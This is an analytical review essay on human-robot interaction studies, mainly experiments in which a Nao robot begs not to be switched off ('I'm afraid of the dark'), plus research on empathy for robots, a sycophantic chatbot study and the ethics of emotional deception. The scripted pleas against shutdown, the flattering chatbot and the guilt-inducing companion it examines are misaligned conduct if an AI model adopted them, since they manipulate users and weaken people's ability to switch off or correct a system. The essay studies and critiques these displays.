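The students in Duisburg who left the robot on were not disobeying anyone. At the University of Debrecen in Hungary, Őrsi and colleagues tested what happens when a Nao robot's request contradicts a human's instruction. Their 106 students, whose average age was 21, had never dealt with a humanoid robot before. The experimenter told each student at the start to switch the robot on, complete a task with it and then switch it off. When the student was about to switch it off, the Nao said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

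The task was to cross a board of 21 tiles showing landscapes. The researchers varied how much the student and the robot depended on each other, because people tend to give more weight to a partner they depend on. They also cite earlier work in which a robot was more persuasive as an equal than as an authority.

| Student's role | What happened | Counted as leaving Nao on |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Student and robot each guided the other across a board | 13 of 38 (34%) |
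| Superior | Student guided the robot | 10 of 35 (29%) |
| Conversation only | Student told the robot about a route through an imagined landscape | 12 of 33 (36%) |

The role made no clear difference (p = .78). Equals spared the robot 6 percentage points more often than superiors, but the interval runs from −16 to 27, so a moderate effect remains possible. The roles also differed in how much the students talked, since those in the conversation group talked the whole time while superiors mostly answered the robot's questions.

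The overall share of 33 percent (interval 24 to 42) includes students who told the experimenter that they did not know what to do. The experimenter sat behind a partition in the same room and told anyone who was reluctant or unsure that they could safely turn Nao off without harming it. According to the description of the procedure, everyone eventually switched it off.

The 33 percent therefore measures first reactions. Bartneck and colleagues looked at whether the iCat ended up off, and by that standard nobody in Debrecen gave in to the plea either. This may explain much of the gap between a third of the students in Debrecen and none of the 38 people in Eindhoven. The match with Duisburg's 30 percent is also less impressive, because nobody there reassured the 13 students who spared the robot, and some of them might have pressed the button if someone had.

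About a third of students balked both in Debrecen, where they had an instruction, and in Duisburg, where they had a free choice, so the instruction does not seem to have made them much less willing to hesitate. But students can easily ask for advice when an experimenter is within earshot, whereas a student alone in a room has to decide. A direct test would keep the robot's plea the same and randomly assign people to a free choice, an instruction or a repeated order.

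Students in Debrecen took an average of 19.6 seconds to decide whether to switch off the robot. Those who left it on took longer than those who switched it off, and the gap was widest among superiors, who refused the robot's request quickly but were slow to agree to it. The researchers suggest that people find it harder to accept a request from a robot they have been directing. However, only ten superiors left the robot on, and the way the researchers classified answers may explain part of the pattern. Someone who thinks for a minute and then says "I don't know" counts as having spared the robot, so indecision alone would make that group slower.

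In the 2014 tower experiment, what people did was closely related to what they thought the task required. When asked whether the robot was "supposed to" knock down the red tower, those who had it toppled gave an average rating of 7.7 out of 9, and those who spared it gave 3.9 (p = .0008). The instructions were deliberately vague, so the two groups could reasonably have understood them differently. But participants answered after the task, and those who had backed down when the robot sobbed might have found it comforting to conclude that the tower had never needed to fall.

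### Attitudes, empathy and age

In Duisburg, the plea delayed students who were friendly towards robots more than hostile ones. Őrsi and colleagues expected hostile students in Debrecen to switch the robot off more often, but students who switched it off did not differ significantly in negative attitudes from those who left it on (p = .39). A model with many variables also failed to predict the decision (p = .38). After trying several smaller models, they arrived at one with three predictors, in which each extra point of negative attitude multiplied the odds of switching off by 1.67 (p = .033).

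That result deserves less confidence than its p value suggests, because researchers who try several models and keep the best-fitting one are likely to keep some chance patterns with it. The model accounts for only about 10 percent of the variation.

The study's other two predictors of leaving Nao on were how comfortable students had felt with the robot and how tense its request had made them. Each extra point of tension multiplied the odds of leaving Nao on by about 1.4. The researchers took this as a sign that discomfort makes people give in. But the tension questions covered how unsure students had been about turning Nao off and how hard they had found it to choose between the robot and the experimenter. Unsure students were counted as having left it on, so the questionnaire partly measured the same thing as the outcome.

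All the students in Debrecen heard the plea, so a link between their attitudes toward robots and the decision to switch the robot off could also mean that people who like robots are reluctant to switch any robot off. It is also unclear whether more compassionate people respond more strongly to a robot's plea or are just gentler with robots in general. They hesitated longer before striking a toy robot in an experiment by Darling and colleagues, but the toy showed no distress. Settling the question would require comparing how people respond to a pleading robot and a silent one.

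Children are the most likely to take a robot's objections at face value. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 90 American children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Robovie shook hands with each child, showed them an aquarium, hugged them and played a guessing game. A second experimenter then interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie replied that this was unfair and hurt its feelings, and at the closet door it said, "I'm scared of being in the closet."

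Almost none of the children spoke up while the robot Robovie was being put in the closet, although 58 percent looked at the experimenter they already knew. In the interview afterwards, 54 percent said it was not all right to have put Robovie there, compared with 98 percent for a person in a similar situation and none for a broom.

| Age | Wrong to put Robovie in the closet | Robovie has feelings | Moral standing (0–14) |
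|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 57% | 67% | 8.3 |
| 12 | 70% | 70% | 8.9 |
| 15 | 37% | 43% | 5.6 |

The last column gives the total score on 14 questions about how people should treat Robovie, such as whether it was wrong to end its turn in the game and whether someone may sell it. The 15-year-olds scored clearly lower than the younger children. On the closet question, the drop from age 9 to age 15 is 20 points, with an interval from −5 to 45. The 12-year-olds were the most protective on that question, so sympathy does not fall steadily with age.

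Kahn and colleagues warn against concluding that children grow out of their concern for Robovie, because they tested no adults and teenagers may be more sceptical about robots than any other age group. The study also had no comparison group in which Robovie went into the closet without complaint. Seventy-three percent of the children thought it was wrong to stop Robovie's turn in the game, but many might have thought so even if it had kept quiet. The comparison with a broom shows how children judge an object, but measuring the effect of pleading requires comparing a Robovie that objects with one that does not.

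The children's judgements also went well beyond anything they did. An adult was in charge, nobody invited them to intervene, and the scene was over quickly, so their silence is weak evidence of indifference. But the study measured what children think of overriding a robot's plea, not whether a plea changes how they treat the robot themselves. Most of them believed Robovie was acting on its own, and 81 percent disagreed when the interviewer mentioned another child who thought someone at a computer was controlling it.

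### Repetition, stakes and culture

None of the experiments in the first table brought people back on another day to hear the same machine plead again. The closest are the Tufts robot, which protested up to three times in one session, and the chatbot Jessie, which said goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes. Familiarity could change the effect in either direction. Surprise should wear off, and someone who has heard the line about the dark every evening for a month may ignore it. But a person who has lived with a robot for a year may care about it more. Őrsi and colleagues call for a test with people who use robots regularly, and expect that those who know more about how a robot works will be less inclined to see intentions in it. Seo and colleagues also want to know how longer relationships change people's reactions, but they advise against erasing someone's long-term companion to study this.

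The stakes in these experiments were low. The most anyone risked losing was a better chance of winning $100 in a lottery. Students in Debrecen received either 3,000 forints (about 13 euros) or nothing, regardless of what they did with the robot. Some experiments on robots that give orders without showing distress have required more of participants. Őrsi and colleagues describe one in which a robot resembling a famous person gave immoral instructions, and most participants hesitated and then obeyed. They also imagine people in a burning building following a robot away from the marked exit. An experimenter could measure how much a plea is worth by offering people different sums to switch off a pleading or a silent robot, and finding the sum at which they switch off both equally often.

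Őrsi and colleagues also ask for tests in more cultures, citing a 2008 comparison of Japan, Korea and the United States that found systematic differences in what people assume about robots. The similar percentages in Duisburg and Debrecen are weak evidence about culture, because the two experiments differed in many other ways. Most participants in both places were also students in their twenties, who are more like each other than like the older people in either country who may one day have a robot at home.

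## What people believe and feel when they give in

In Duisburg, in Debrecen and at Tufts, roughly a third to a half of the people who heard a Nao robot object gave in, at least at first. Some may have believed that it was frightened or upset. Others may have felt sorry for a machine they knew could feel nothing, or responded out of habit without feeling much. The evidence suggests that a machine's displays of distress can affect people who do not believe it is suffering. But few researchers have measured belief, feeling and behaviour in the same people.

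### Four ways to find a robot believable

Briggs and Scheutz argued that a robot's protest can work only if people find the robot believable, and they distinguished four senses of "believable."

| Sense | What happens in the person | Evidence from the tower experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Responding as if | They treat the robot as they would treat a more sophisticated being, whatever they think of it | Many sent the robot to another tower, and some bargained with it |
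| Feeling as if | They have a feeling like the one that a living being in the same situation would give them | The protest made them uncomfortable |
| Recognising the display | They can tell what the robot's behaviour represents, such as crying | Not tested separately, though some people wrote about the crying |
| Believing in the inner state | They think that the robot really is upset | Little support |

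People have to recognise that a robot is displaying distress before they can respond or feel as if it were upset, or believe that it is. But they can recognise distress without being affected, as when someone sees that a cartoon character is crying and feels nothing. Briggs and Scheutz wanted to know whether people would give in if they only responded or felt as if the robot were upset, or whether they would have to believe it was.

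Briggs and Scheutz concluded that their data supported both ideas, that people respond as if the robot's distress were real and that they feel as if it were. The evidence for feeling is stronger, because the protest made people much less comfortable. But a person might also move on to another tower if a machine had stopped working, and a person who bargains with a robot may be making a sensible guess about how to deal with it. Briggs and Scheutz compare this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which people predict what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Someone can deliberately take this stance towards a chess program without any feeling for it.

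Briggs and Scheutz had also predicted that people who thought the robot had more agency would be more reluctant to topple the tower. In their second experiment, people who spared the tower thought the robot was more autonomous than the others did. But they were no more likely to call it human-like when asked to place it between a human and a computer, a surveillance camera or a remote-controlled system. Students in the third experiment rated their robot as more autonomous than students in the second had, but they were no more likely to spare the tower.

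These questions are about agency, but sobbing is a sign of experience. A person can think that a robot acts on its own, as a robot vacuum cleaner does, without thinking it can be sad. Briggs and Scheutz do not report asking participants whether the Nao had really been upset, so their experiments hardly test the belief that matters most for a distress display.

Among the 27 people in the second and third experiments, women rated their comfort with ordering the robot to topple the tower at 3.0 out of 9, and men at 4.9 (p = .057). Women were also less inclined than men to agree that some robots have, or soon will have, their own desires and goals (3.3 against 5.3, p = .044). This is weak evidence that people can feel worse about giving such an order without believing more strongly that robots have desires, because the samples were small, the researchers tested many questions, and the one about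 desires was not about this particular Nao.

### What each explanation predicts

At least seven explanations could account for why people give in to a machine, and each makes a different prediction.

| Explanation | What experiments should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Automatic social habit | The display works on people who deny that the machine has feelings, and works best when they have no time to think |
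| Felt empathy | The display causes arousal or distress, and people who feel more give in more |
| Guilt | The effect is largest when people do the harm themselves, and they expect to blame themselves for it |
| Belief in a mind | People who think that the machine can suffer give in more, and information about its inner life changes the effect |
| Respect for a stated wish | A calm request works about as well as a frightened one |
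| Curiosity or surprise | Any unexpected remark has a similar effect, which fades with repetition |
| Doing what the experimenter seems to want | People's choices depend on what they think the task requires |

Several of these explanations can apply to the same person. A student may pause because the plea is surprising, feel a little sorry for the robot, and then leave it on because nobody seems to mind.

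### Feeling for a machine in trouble

Researchers can test for empathy by recording the body's reactions, which people control less easily than their answers to a questionnaire. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues showed people one video of Pleo, a robot dinosaur, being treated kindly and another of it being tortured. Viewers were more physiologically aroused during the torture video. Afterwards they reported more negative feelings, fewer positive ones, and concern for the robot.

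Guilt cannot explain this, because the viewers had done nothing to the robot. But the person also behaves differently in the friendly and violent videos, so viewers may partly have disliked watching cruelty. Half of the participants had played with a Pleo for ten minutes beforehand, which made no detectable difference. In Duisburg, too, ten minutes of friendly conversation did not make students more likely to spare the robot.

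The same group then scanned the brains of 14 people to compare their responses to robots and humans. The victim in the videos was a person dressed in green, a small green robot or a green box, according to Bushwick's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*. Kind treatment of the human and of the robot led to similar activity in limbic structures, brain regions linked to emotion, according to IEEE Spectrum's *brain scans show humans feel for robots*. Responses to violence were also similar, though the differences suggested more concern for the human. The researchers had expected much weaker responses to the robot.

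With 14 people, though, a study can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more between two conditions, so it could easily miss a moderate one. Limbic activity also accompanies many emotions, so disgust at the attacker and pity for the victim might look much the same in the scanner.

Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, recorded electrical activity at the scalps of 15 students, a method that times brain responses to within milliseconds. The students saw photographs of a human or robot hand either being cut by a knife or lying safely beside it. The researchers looked mainly at the P3, a positive wave measured from 350 to 650 milliseconds after each picture appeared.

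In the later part of this wave, after 500 milliseconds, painful pictures produced a larger response than harmless ones for both human and robot hands. In the earlier part, this difference was significant for human hands (p = .018) but not for robot hands (p = .38). Suzuki and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to take a robot's perspective. But they advise caution, because a direct comparison of the effect between human and robot hands was not significant (p = .079).

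The clearest difference came slightly earlier, between 300 and 350 milliseconds, when painful pictures of the robot hand produced a larger response than painful pictures of the human hand. The researchers think a knife cutting a robot's hand may look unnatural. If so, people respond differently to a robot in trouble than to a human partly because the robot seems strange, which fits the idea that surprise affects people's hesitation.

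The similar late responses may also mean that the students recognised pain without feeling empathy. On some trials, they had to press a button to say whether the picture was painful, so they were looking for pain throughout. A student may have classed a robot finger under a knife as "painful" without feeling anything. Suzuki and colleagues cite earlier research in which such late responses shrank when people paid no attention to the pain. In the students' later ratings, the difference in rated pain between the harmful and harmless scenes was larger for human hands than for robot hands. The robot hand gave no sign of pain, so this experiment did not test the effect of a distress display.

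In the Denver study *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) showed 39 students photographs of ten human and ten robot faces, with or without a needle that seemed to pierce the skin or casing. The students rated how much pain each face was feeling on a five-point scale. They gave human faces higher ratings than robot faces (p = .002), but the needle raised the ratings of both by the same amount.

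Sensors on the students' foreheads, which tracked blood oxygen in the front of the brain, showed no difference between humans and robots. But they also showed no difference between faces pierced by a needle and untouched faces, even human ones, so the result cannot show that people respond to robots and humans alike.

The study did find a link with *personal distress*, the tendency to become anxious when others are suffering. At one place on the left of the forehead, people with more of this trait had stronger responses to pierced faces and weaker ones to untouched faces, whether the faces were human or robot. The researchers suggest that these people were working harder to control their feelings. They corrected for testing 20 places on the head, but they also tested four empathy scales and two blood signals, so another team would need to confirm the link. If it holds, some people may give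 in to a plea to relieve their own discomfort rather than out of concern for the machine.

Before the main study, the Denver researchers asked 63 people online for words to describe what each face was feeling. The most common word for a robot with a needle in its face was "pain", which made up 179 of 1,550 words, almost the same share as for humans (167 of 1,546). But the question assumed that the robot was feeling something. People also described untouched robots as sad, happy or afraid, and presumably few of them believed that a photograph of an idle robot showed real fear.

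The difference between feeling and believing is easier to see with embarrassment. In *Empathic embarrassment towards non-human agents in virtual environments* (Hapuarachchi, Higashihata and colleagues, 2023), 24 people, nearly all men, wore headsets and watched a human or a robot character in a crowd. In the embarrassing scenes, the character walked into an automatic door, stumbled, dozed off in class or danced badly in front of an audience. In the others, it did something ordinary in the same place. Viewers rated their own embarrassment and how embarrassed they thought the character was.

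Viewers thought the human felt much more embarrassment than the robot when something embarrassing happened (p < .001). Viewers' own embarrassment was higher overall when they watched the human, but the embarrassing scenes raised it by a similar amount for both characters (p = .78 for a difference). So viewers may have felt for the robot almost as they did for the human, even though they thought it felt much less. With 24 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. In the 17 people with usable skin recordings, sweating tended to be stronger for the embarrassed human than for the robot.

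All these studies measured what people felt while watching, but none measured whether people who felt more would do more for the robot. In the tower experiments, people who gave in reported about as much discomfort as those who did not. There is therefore reasonable evidence that people feel empathy for robots, but much less that empathy is why they comply.

### Do people think the robot can hurt?

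People may also come to believe in a robot's suffering because someone is harming it, an effect psychologists call the *harm-made mind*. In the theory behind it, people understand every moral wrong as involving someone who intends harm and someone who suffers it, so when they see an intentional harm without an obvious sufferer, they credit the victim with a capacity for pain. In the original study, by Ward and colleagues, people credited a robot, a patient in a persistent vegetative state and a dead person with more capacity for pain when someone had deliberately harmed them.

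In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024), Wieringa, Müller and colleagues repeated the robot version in two online experiments, with 429 and 677 people. Participants read about a Dr Richardson who regularly either re-oiled the circuits of a robot called George or stabbed its sensors with a scalpel. Half read that George could detect and show emotions such as happiness and fear, and the others that it had no emotional abilities. All participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that George could feel pain.

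| Experiment | Description of George | Stabbed | Re-oiled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows emotions | 2.95 | 2.61 | 0.34 |
| 1 | No emotional abilities | 2.09 | 1.84 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Shows emotions | 2.73 | 2.14 | 0.59 |
| 2 | No emotional abilities | 1.57 | 1.34 | 0.23 |

Harm raised the ratings only a little. The published test statistics correspond to a Cohen's d of roughly 0.24 in the first experiment and 0.29 in the second, while the smallest effect that Ward and colleagues had reported was 0.38. The description of George had a larger effect, with d values of about 0.6 and 0.8. Harm did not raise the ratings reliably more when George was emotional. Every average in the table is well below 4, the middle of the scale, so people generally disagreed that George could feel pain, even when it showed emotions and someone was stabbing it.

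Harm did not raise people's ratings of George's mind as a whole, which covered 18 capacities such as making plans and feeling fear. Wieringa and colleagues split this result into two opposing parts:

Total effect of harm = effect through perceived pain + remaining effect.

- Experiment 1: −0.05 = 0.13 − 0.18
- Experiment 2: −0.01 = 0.20 − 0.21

They interpret the negative remainder as dehumanisation. To make the harm seem acceptable, people may deny that a victim has a mind, as many do with the animals they eat. Alternatively, people may first react to the harm automatically and then reason their way back to seeing George as only a robot.

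The negative part may also be an artifact of the method. People who readily believe that robots feel pain probably attribute other capacities to them too, whatever happens to George. The analysis assumes that these ratings are linked because perceived pain makes people see more mind, which produces a positive part. Since the total is close to zero, the remainder must then be negative, even if nobody has denied that George has any of these capacities. An experiment that directly changed people's beliefs about George's pain would avoid this problem.

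On a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right), readers rated the stabbing at 2.3 in the first experiment and 2.7 in the second, compared with 5.1 for the re-oiling in both. Whether George could show emotions made no clear difference to these ratings, though there was weak evidence in both experiments that readers thought the stabbing a little worse when it could (p of about .08). So people who doubted that George could feel pain still thought it wrong to stab it. They also judged Dr Richardson much less kind and helpful.

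This may help explain why people spare a pleading robot without believing in its fear. They could refuse to override a plea because they would think less of anyone who did, including themselves. The 21-year-old in Duisburg who wrote about what a good human wants seems to have had a similar idea. But readers were judging someone who stabbed a robot out of envy or boredom, which is much worse than switching off a machine after an interview.

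The best evidence that believing a robot has feelings affects people's choices comes from moral dilemmas. Wieringa and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Nijssen and colleagues in which people were less likely to sacrifice a robot to save a group of humans if they thought the robot had feelings. Sparing the robot in such a dilemma means letting people die, so the result suggests that this belief can matter even when the stakes are high. But the dilemmas were hypothetical, and people might act differently in a real emergency.

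Believing that a robot can perceive how it is treated also does not guarantee kindness. In their 2023 review, Chin and colleagues describe a study of children aged five to nine who had insulted, obstructed or hit a robot. More than half said it could perceive the abuse. Some were curious about how it would react, or whether it would enjoy the abuse, and its reaction gave them a reason to continue.

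### Habit, guilt and what the task requires

If people give in automatically and resist only by thinking, those who spared the robot should decide faster than those who switched it off. In Debrecen, those who spared Nao took longer, though the way the researchers counted undecided students may explain this. In Duisburg, the longer waits among people who switched the robot off after it pleaded could equally well mean that they were overcoming a quick impulse to spare it or that the plea surprised them. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by giving some people three seconds to decide and others a minute.

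The evidence for guilt is weak. In the third tower experiment, people who had toppled the tower were more likely to feel that the robot had followed their gaze (p = .008), and Briggs and Scheutz thought this might be a sign of guilt. But the two people who felt most strongly that the robot had followed their gaze expressed no regret. Women who had toppled the tower were less keen to meet robots again, but this result came from only two women, who also had low expectations of what robots would ever be able to do. Ratings of guilt did not explain why people stayed with the chatbot Jessie either, though guilt may only develop in a longer relationship.

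There is better evidence that people give in out of respect for the robot's stated wish. Many of those who spared the robot in Duisburg, and most of those who spared the tower after a written protest, mentioned what the robot wanted. To test whether emotion adds anything, Briggs and Scheutz suggested using a robot that had not built the tower and would object on principle, for example by saying that it is unethical to destroy another agent's property.

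Participants may also have been trying to work out what the researchers wanted. Across the second and third tower experiments, people who toppled the red tower rated the robot as less cooperative than those who spared it (5.7 against 7.7 out of 9), although the robot had objected to both groups. Briggs and Scheutz suggest that those who toppled it thought the robot had a duty to knock down every tower, while the others judged it by its work on the blue and yellow ones. If so, the decision depended partly on how people read the instructions. That would not explain why people felt much more uncomfortable after the robot protested than when it did not.

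### Does it help to know that it is a machine?

No participant in the London experiment thought that the virtual woman was alive, but half of those who could see and hear her wanted to stop shocking her. So knowing that a character is artificial does not by itself remove its influence. But people may know this without thinking about it when a robot cries out. If so, as the media equation implies, reminding them at the right moment should weaken the effect of a plea.

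The experiment with George partly tests this, because half of the readers had just read that it had no emotional abilities. This lowered their ratings of its capacity for pain by about a point or slightly less. Harm to George still raised those ratings slightly, and the increase was not reliably different from the increase for the George that showed emotions. In the bargaining games, telling people that a program was making the decisions may have weakened the effect of a virtual opponent's face, but the experiments were too small to establish that.

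*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a parallel from a larger experiment on a different kind of influence. It tested labels on a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters people and agrees with them even when they are wrong. The 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as justified. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The first stated that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them when they were wrong, and the third added that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

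The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on any measure. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But no label clearly changed how right people thought they had been, or whether they meant to apologise or make amends. People who saw the warnings also still felt understood and cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through such feelings, while labels appeal to deliberate judgement.

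The title slightly overstates the evidence. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest effect worth caring about. For people's belief that they were in the right, the 95% intervals for the two stronger warnings include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so the warnings may have helped slightly. Every participant talked to the flattering version, so the experiment did not measure how much influence the labels could have removed. Participants also probably learned nothing from the banner saying that they were talking to an AI system, since they had signed up to chat with one.

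A warning label may have a different effect on pleas than on flattery. Flattery is about the user, who has reasons to want it to be true, while "I am scared" is a claim about the machine, which a label can directly contradict. But a label doesn't address the awkwardness of ignoring a request or the curiosity about what a robot will do next.

Researchers could use the Duisburg design to test directly whether students who give in believe the robot is afraid. Before the session, some students would read that Nao plays recorded lines and has no feelings, and others would not. Half of each group would then hear the plea. If the notice reduced the plea's effect, some of the students who gave in without reading it had probably believed the fear was real, or had not stopped to doubt it.

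## Whether a plea without feeling is manipulation

Many people who hesitated when a robot pleaded with them probably doubted that it could suffer, and some seem to have spared it out of curiosity or respect for its request. This complicates the usual objection that such displays trick people into helping someone who does not exist.

The complaint has four steps:

1. A machine that pleads or cries gives people a reason to act, because someone appears to be afraid or in pain.
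2. Nobody is afraid or in pain.
3. People change what they do for that reason.
4. They would reject the reason if they thought it over.

If all four are right, the designer has got people to act on a false reason that they would reject on reflection. Most people would call that manipulation, even if the designer meant well.

### Testing the complaint against the experiments

For the robots in these experiments, there is no serious doubt that nobody was suffering, since researchers had scripted what they said and did.

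It is harder to establish that people acted because of the apparent suffering. Some of the students who spared the Nao robot in Duisburg felt sorry for it, but others gave reasons unrelated to its professed fear. Many of the people who wrote back to the needy chatbot Jessie were just being polite.

Someone who answers a chatbot out of politeness need not believe anything false, so the four steps do not apply to them. But politeness exists to protect people who can feel slighted, and a designer who builds a machine to trigger it is using the habit for another purpose. Users may object to that even though nobody has fooled them. The same goes for curiosity when a chatbot claims to have one more thing to say.

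None of the experimenters gave participants the facts and then asked whether they still approved of their choice. The nearest evidence comes from Debrecen, where the experimenter told hesitant students that they could switch Nao off without harming it, and all of them eventually did. The information may have removed a worry about the robot, or the students may just have been obeying, since the reassurance came from the person who had given the instruction.

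Others would probably stand by their choice. The man in Duisburg who explained his choice by what a good human wants could still give that reason after learning how the robot worked, because it was partly about his own character. The complaint therefore applies to only some of the people who gave in, and the experiments cannot show how many.

### Does a display of emotion deceive anyone?

*The March of the Robot Dogs* (Sparrow, 2002) was an early attack on machines that imitate feeling. Sony advertised its robot dog AIBO as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts", and some researchers hoped that such robots would comfort lonely old people. Sparrow argued that owners could get most of this comfort only by deluding themselves, because they can't love a robot dog as they would a real one without believing at some level that it loves them back. He thinks people have a weak duty to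 themselves to see the world accurately. In his view, owners who fail in this duty are merely foolish, but designers who intend or foresee the delusion do wrong.

Sparrow accepts that owners consciously know they have a robot, but he infers from their love that they must also unconsciously hold a mistaken belief. The experiments give some reason to doubt this. People who watched a robot embarrass itself felt embarrassed for it almost as much as they did for a human, even though they thought the robot felt much less.

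Rodogno (2016) argues in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* that feelings for robot pets need not be sentimental in Sparrow's sense. He draws on the debate about why people have real emotions about characters they know are fictional. The comparison explains feelings better than actions. Theatre audiences do not climb on stage to prevent a murder, whereas some of the students in Duisburg did leave the robot on, although they gave up almost nothing by doing so.

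Sparrow's argument also applies better to a companion chatbot than to a robot's single frightened sentence. He objects mainly to people devoting time and energy to a worthless relationship, and a chatbot can take up hours a day for years, while the sentence takes up a few seconds.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that designers cannot defend a deception by saying they never meant to mislead anyone, because people can form false beliefs without anyone intending it. They focus on the person deceived rather than the deceiver, and hold that the deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society. On this view, the company behind a companion app would be answerable for harm caused by the app's needy replies whether or not anyone designed them, which matters because outsiders cannot tell.

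The philosopher John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, defends emotional displays against the charge of deception. He distinguishes three things a robot might mislead people about:

- In *external state deception*, it misleads them about the world, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment.
- In *superficial state deception*, it appears to have a capacity or feeling that it lacks.
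- In *hidden state deception*, it conceals a capacity that it has, as when a robot turns its eyes away but keeps filming with a hidden camera.

A scripted plea is superficial state deception, which Danaher thinks is usually not deception at all. He bases this on *ethical behaviourism*, the view that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has about what another being feels, at least for deciding how to treat it. Danaher's partner, for example, cannot look inside his mind to check that he loves her, so she has to go by what he does. If a robot behaved in every way as if it cared about someone, he thinks that person should treat the care as genuine. He leaves open what feelings ultimately are.

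However, Danaher requires the behaviour to be complete and consistent, and the Nao's plea was neither. In the functional version of the conversation, the robot showed no sign of feeling for ten minutes and then said it was scared. Danaher points out that eyes painted on a robot are no reason to believe it can see, and a single statement that it is scared is similarly poor evidence of fear.

Ethical behaviourism also has a more general problem when applied to scripted robots, because behaviour is the best evidence of feeling only when nobody has better evidence. A student who learned that researchers had written the Nao's line could explain why the robot said it without supposing that it was afraid. Danaher argues that facts about biology or brains should not override behaviour, but a script is a different kind of fact because it explains the words that seemed to be evidence of feeling.

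Public opinion seems closer to Sparrow's view. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) describes a study that asked almost 500 people about robots that deceive. They found it acceptable for a robot to lie about the outside world to spare someone pain, but not to lie about its own capabilities. They usually blamed others, such as the developers, for the unacceptable lies. A robot that falsely says it is afraid claims a capacity it does not have, so many of the participants would presumably disapprove of its plea.

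### Whose interests the display serves

Danaher suggests that users of any misleading robot ask whose motives lie behind its signals. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after Edmond Rostand's play, in which Cyrano writes love letters for a handsomer man and Roxane falls in love with a person who does not exist. In the experiments, the motives belonged to researchers, who wanted to measure a reaction and explained the deception afterwards. The motives behind a product's signals are likely to be the manufacturer's.

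Users can become attached to robots that feel nothing for them. Scheutz, in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, imagines a hacker who takes control of a household robot and uses its owner's affection to make them buy things. A human friend might feel guilty and stop, but the robot would feel nothing, so the only restraint would be the hacker's conscience. Scheutz argues that human emotions evolved among beings who could return them, which leaves people vulnerable to machines that cannot.

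Later, Scheutz and Briggs described a slower harm, in which people may give a robot time and attention that they would otherwise have given to someone able to suffer. Lonely people are more inclined to see machines as human, so a companion robot could draw them further from others and make them lonelier. In *Examining attachment to robots*, Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues (2022) rank the risks of attachment, from using a robot in a less than ideal way to deception and subconscious influence. They recommend rethinking relationships with robots to keep the benefits and reduce the harm.

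Danaher shares part of this concern. Following the philosopher Avishai Margalit, he distinguishes *thin* relations, such as a purchase, from *thick* ones, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. He thinks a company that markets a robot as a friend should accept those duties. If the robot uses its friendliness to conceal that it is working against the user, he calls this betrayal and considers it worse than the same deception by an ordinary gadget. A companion's show of loneliness could be such a betrayal if the company had trained it to prolong conversations and the loneliness concealed that goal.

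### When a display might be justified

Some deception seems kind. Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (2018) contrasts Kant's view that lying is fundamentally wrong with the view that its consequences determine whether it is wrong. Under the second view, a robot might mislead a panicking person during a rescue so that they survive, or use deception to help manage a patient with dementia. The article does not conclude that robots should have the ability to deceive.

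People can also learn something true from an emotional display. A robot that cries out when its motor is about to fail does not feel pain, but the fault is real, and a cry may get people's attention faster than a warning light. Displays might also discourage violence, though a robot's reaction can be part of the appeal of hurting it, as it was for some children and one person in Munich.

Wieringa, whose team ran the experiments with the stabbed robot George, favours restricting emotional displays while keeping the useful ones. Regulators would then need a way to tell which displays are useful. One possible test is whether a display conveys a fact that matters to the user and that the user could check. A display that signals a failing motor would pass this test, but one that expresses fear of being switched off would not.

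Briggs and Scheutz propose weighing the effects. Briggs and Scheutz ask designers to consider whether the unethical outcomes a display prevents outweigh the distress it causes and the one-sided attachment it may encourage. The comparison can take the form of an inequality, in which a display is justified if

q × e × H > D + A + (1 − q) × e × L.

Here q is the share of protests in which the order would do harm, and e is the display's emotional leverage, measured as the share of people it sways. H is the harm prevented when someone abandons a harmful order, and L is the loss when someone abandons a harmless one. D is the average distress per protest, and A is the harm from attachment. To keep the inequality simple, e is the same for harmful and harmless orders.

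Let e be how much more likely a person is to stop when a robot refuses tearfully rather than calmly. If e is zero, the display cannot be justified, however serious the harm. Nobody has measured e for a protesting robot. The justification also depends on how often the robot is right to protest. Let H be the harm done if the person wrongly continues, and L the loss if the person stops needlessly. If the robot is right nine times out of ten and e is 0.2, the display prevents an average of 0.18 × H of harm per protest and causes an average loss of 0.02 × L. If it is right only half the time, H and L count equally.

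### Three cases

| Case | Who gains | Is the implied claim true? | Would the person endorse the influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot begs to stay on | Its maker, if anyone | No | Some would |
| A robot sobs to stop an unethical order | Whoever the order would harm | The distress is false, but the warning may be true | Probably, if the warning is right |
| A chatbot makes a user feel guilty for leaving | The company | Almost certainly not | Usually not |

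In the laboratory, the Nao's plea to stay on did little harm, since students lost nothing by leaving it on and learned the truth soon afterwards. A manufacturer would find such a plea harder to defend. If there is a good reason to leave a robot running, such as unsaved data or an unfinished update, the robot can state it without a show of fear, which adds nothing the owner needs to know.

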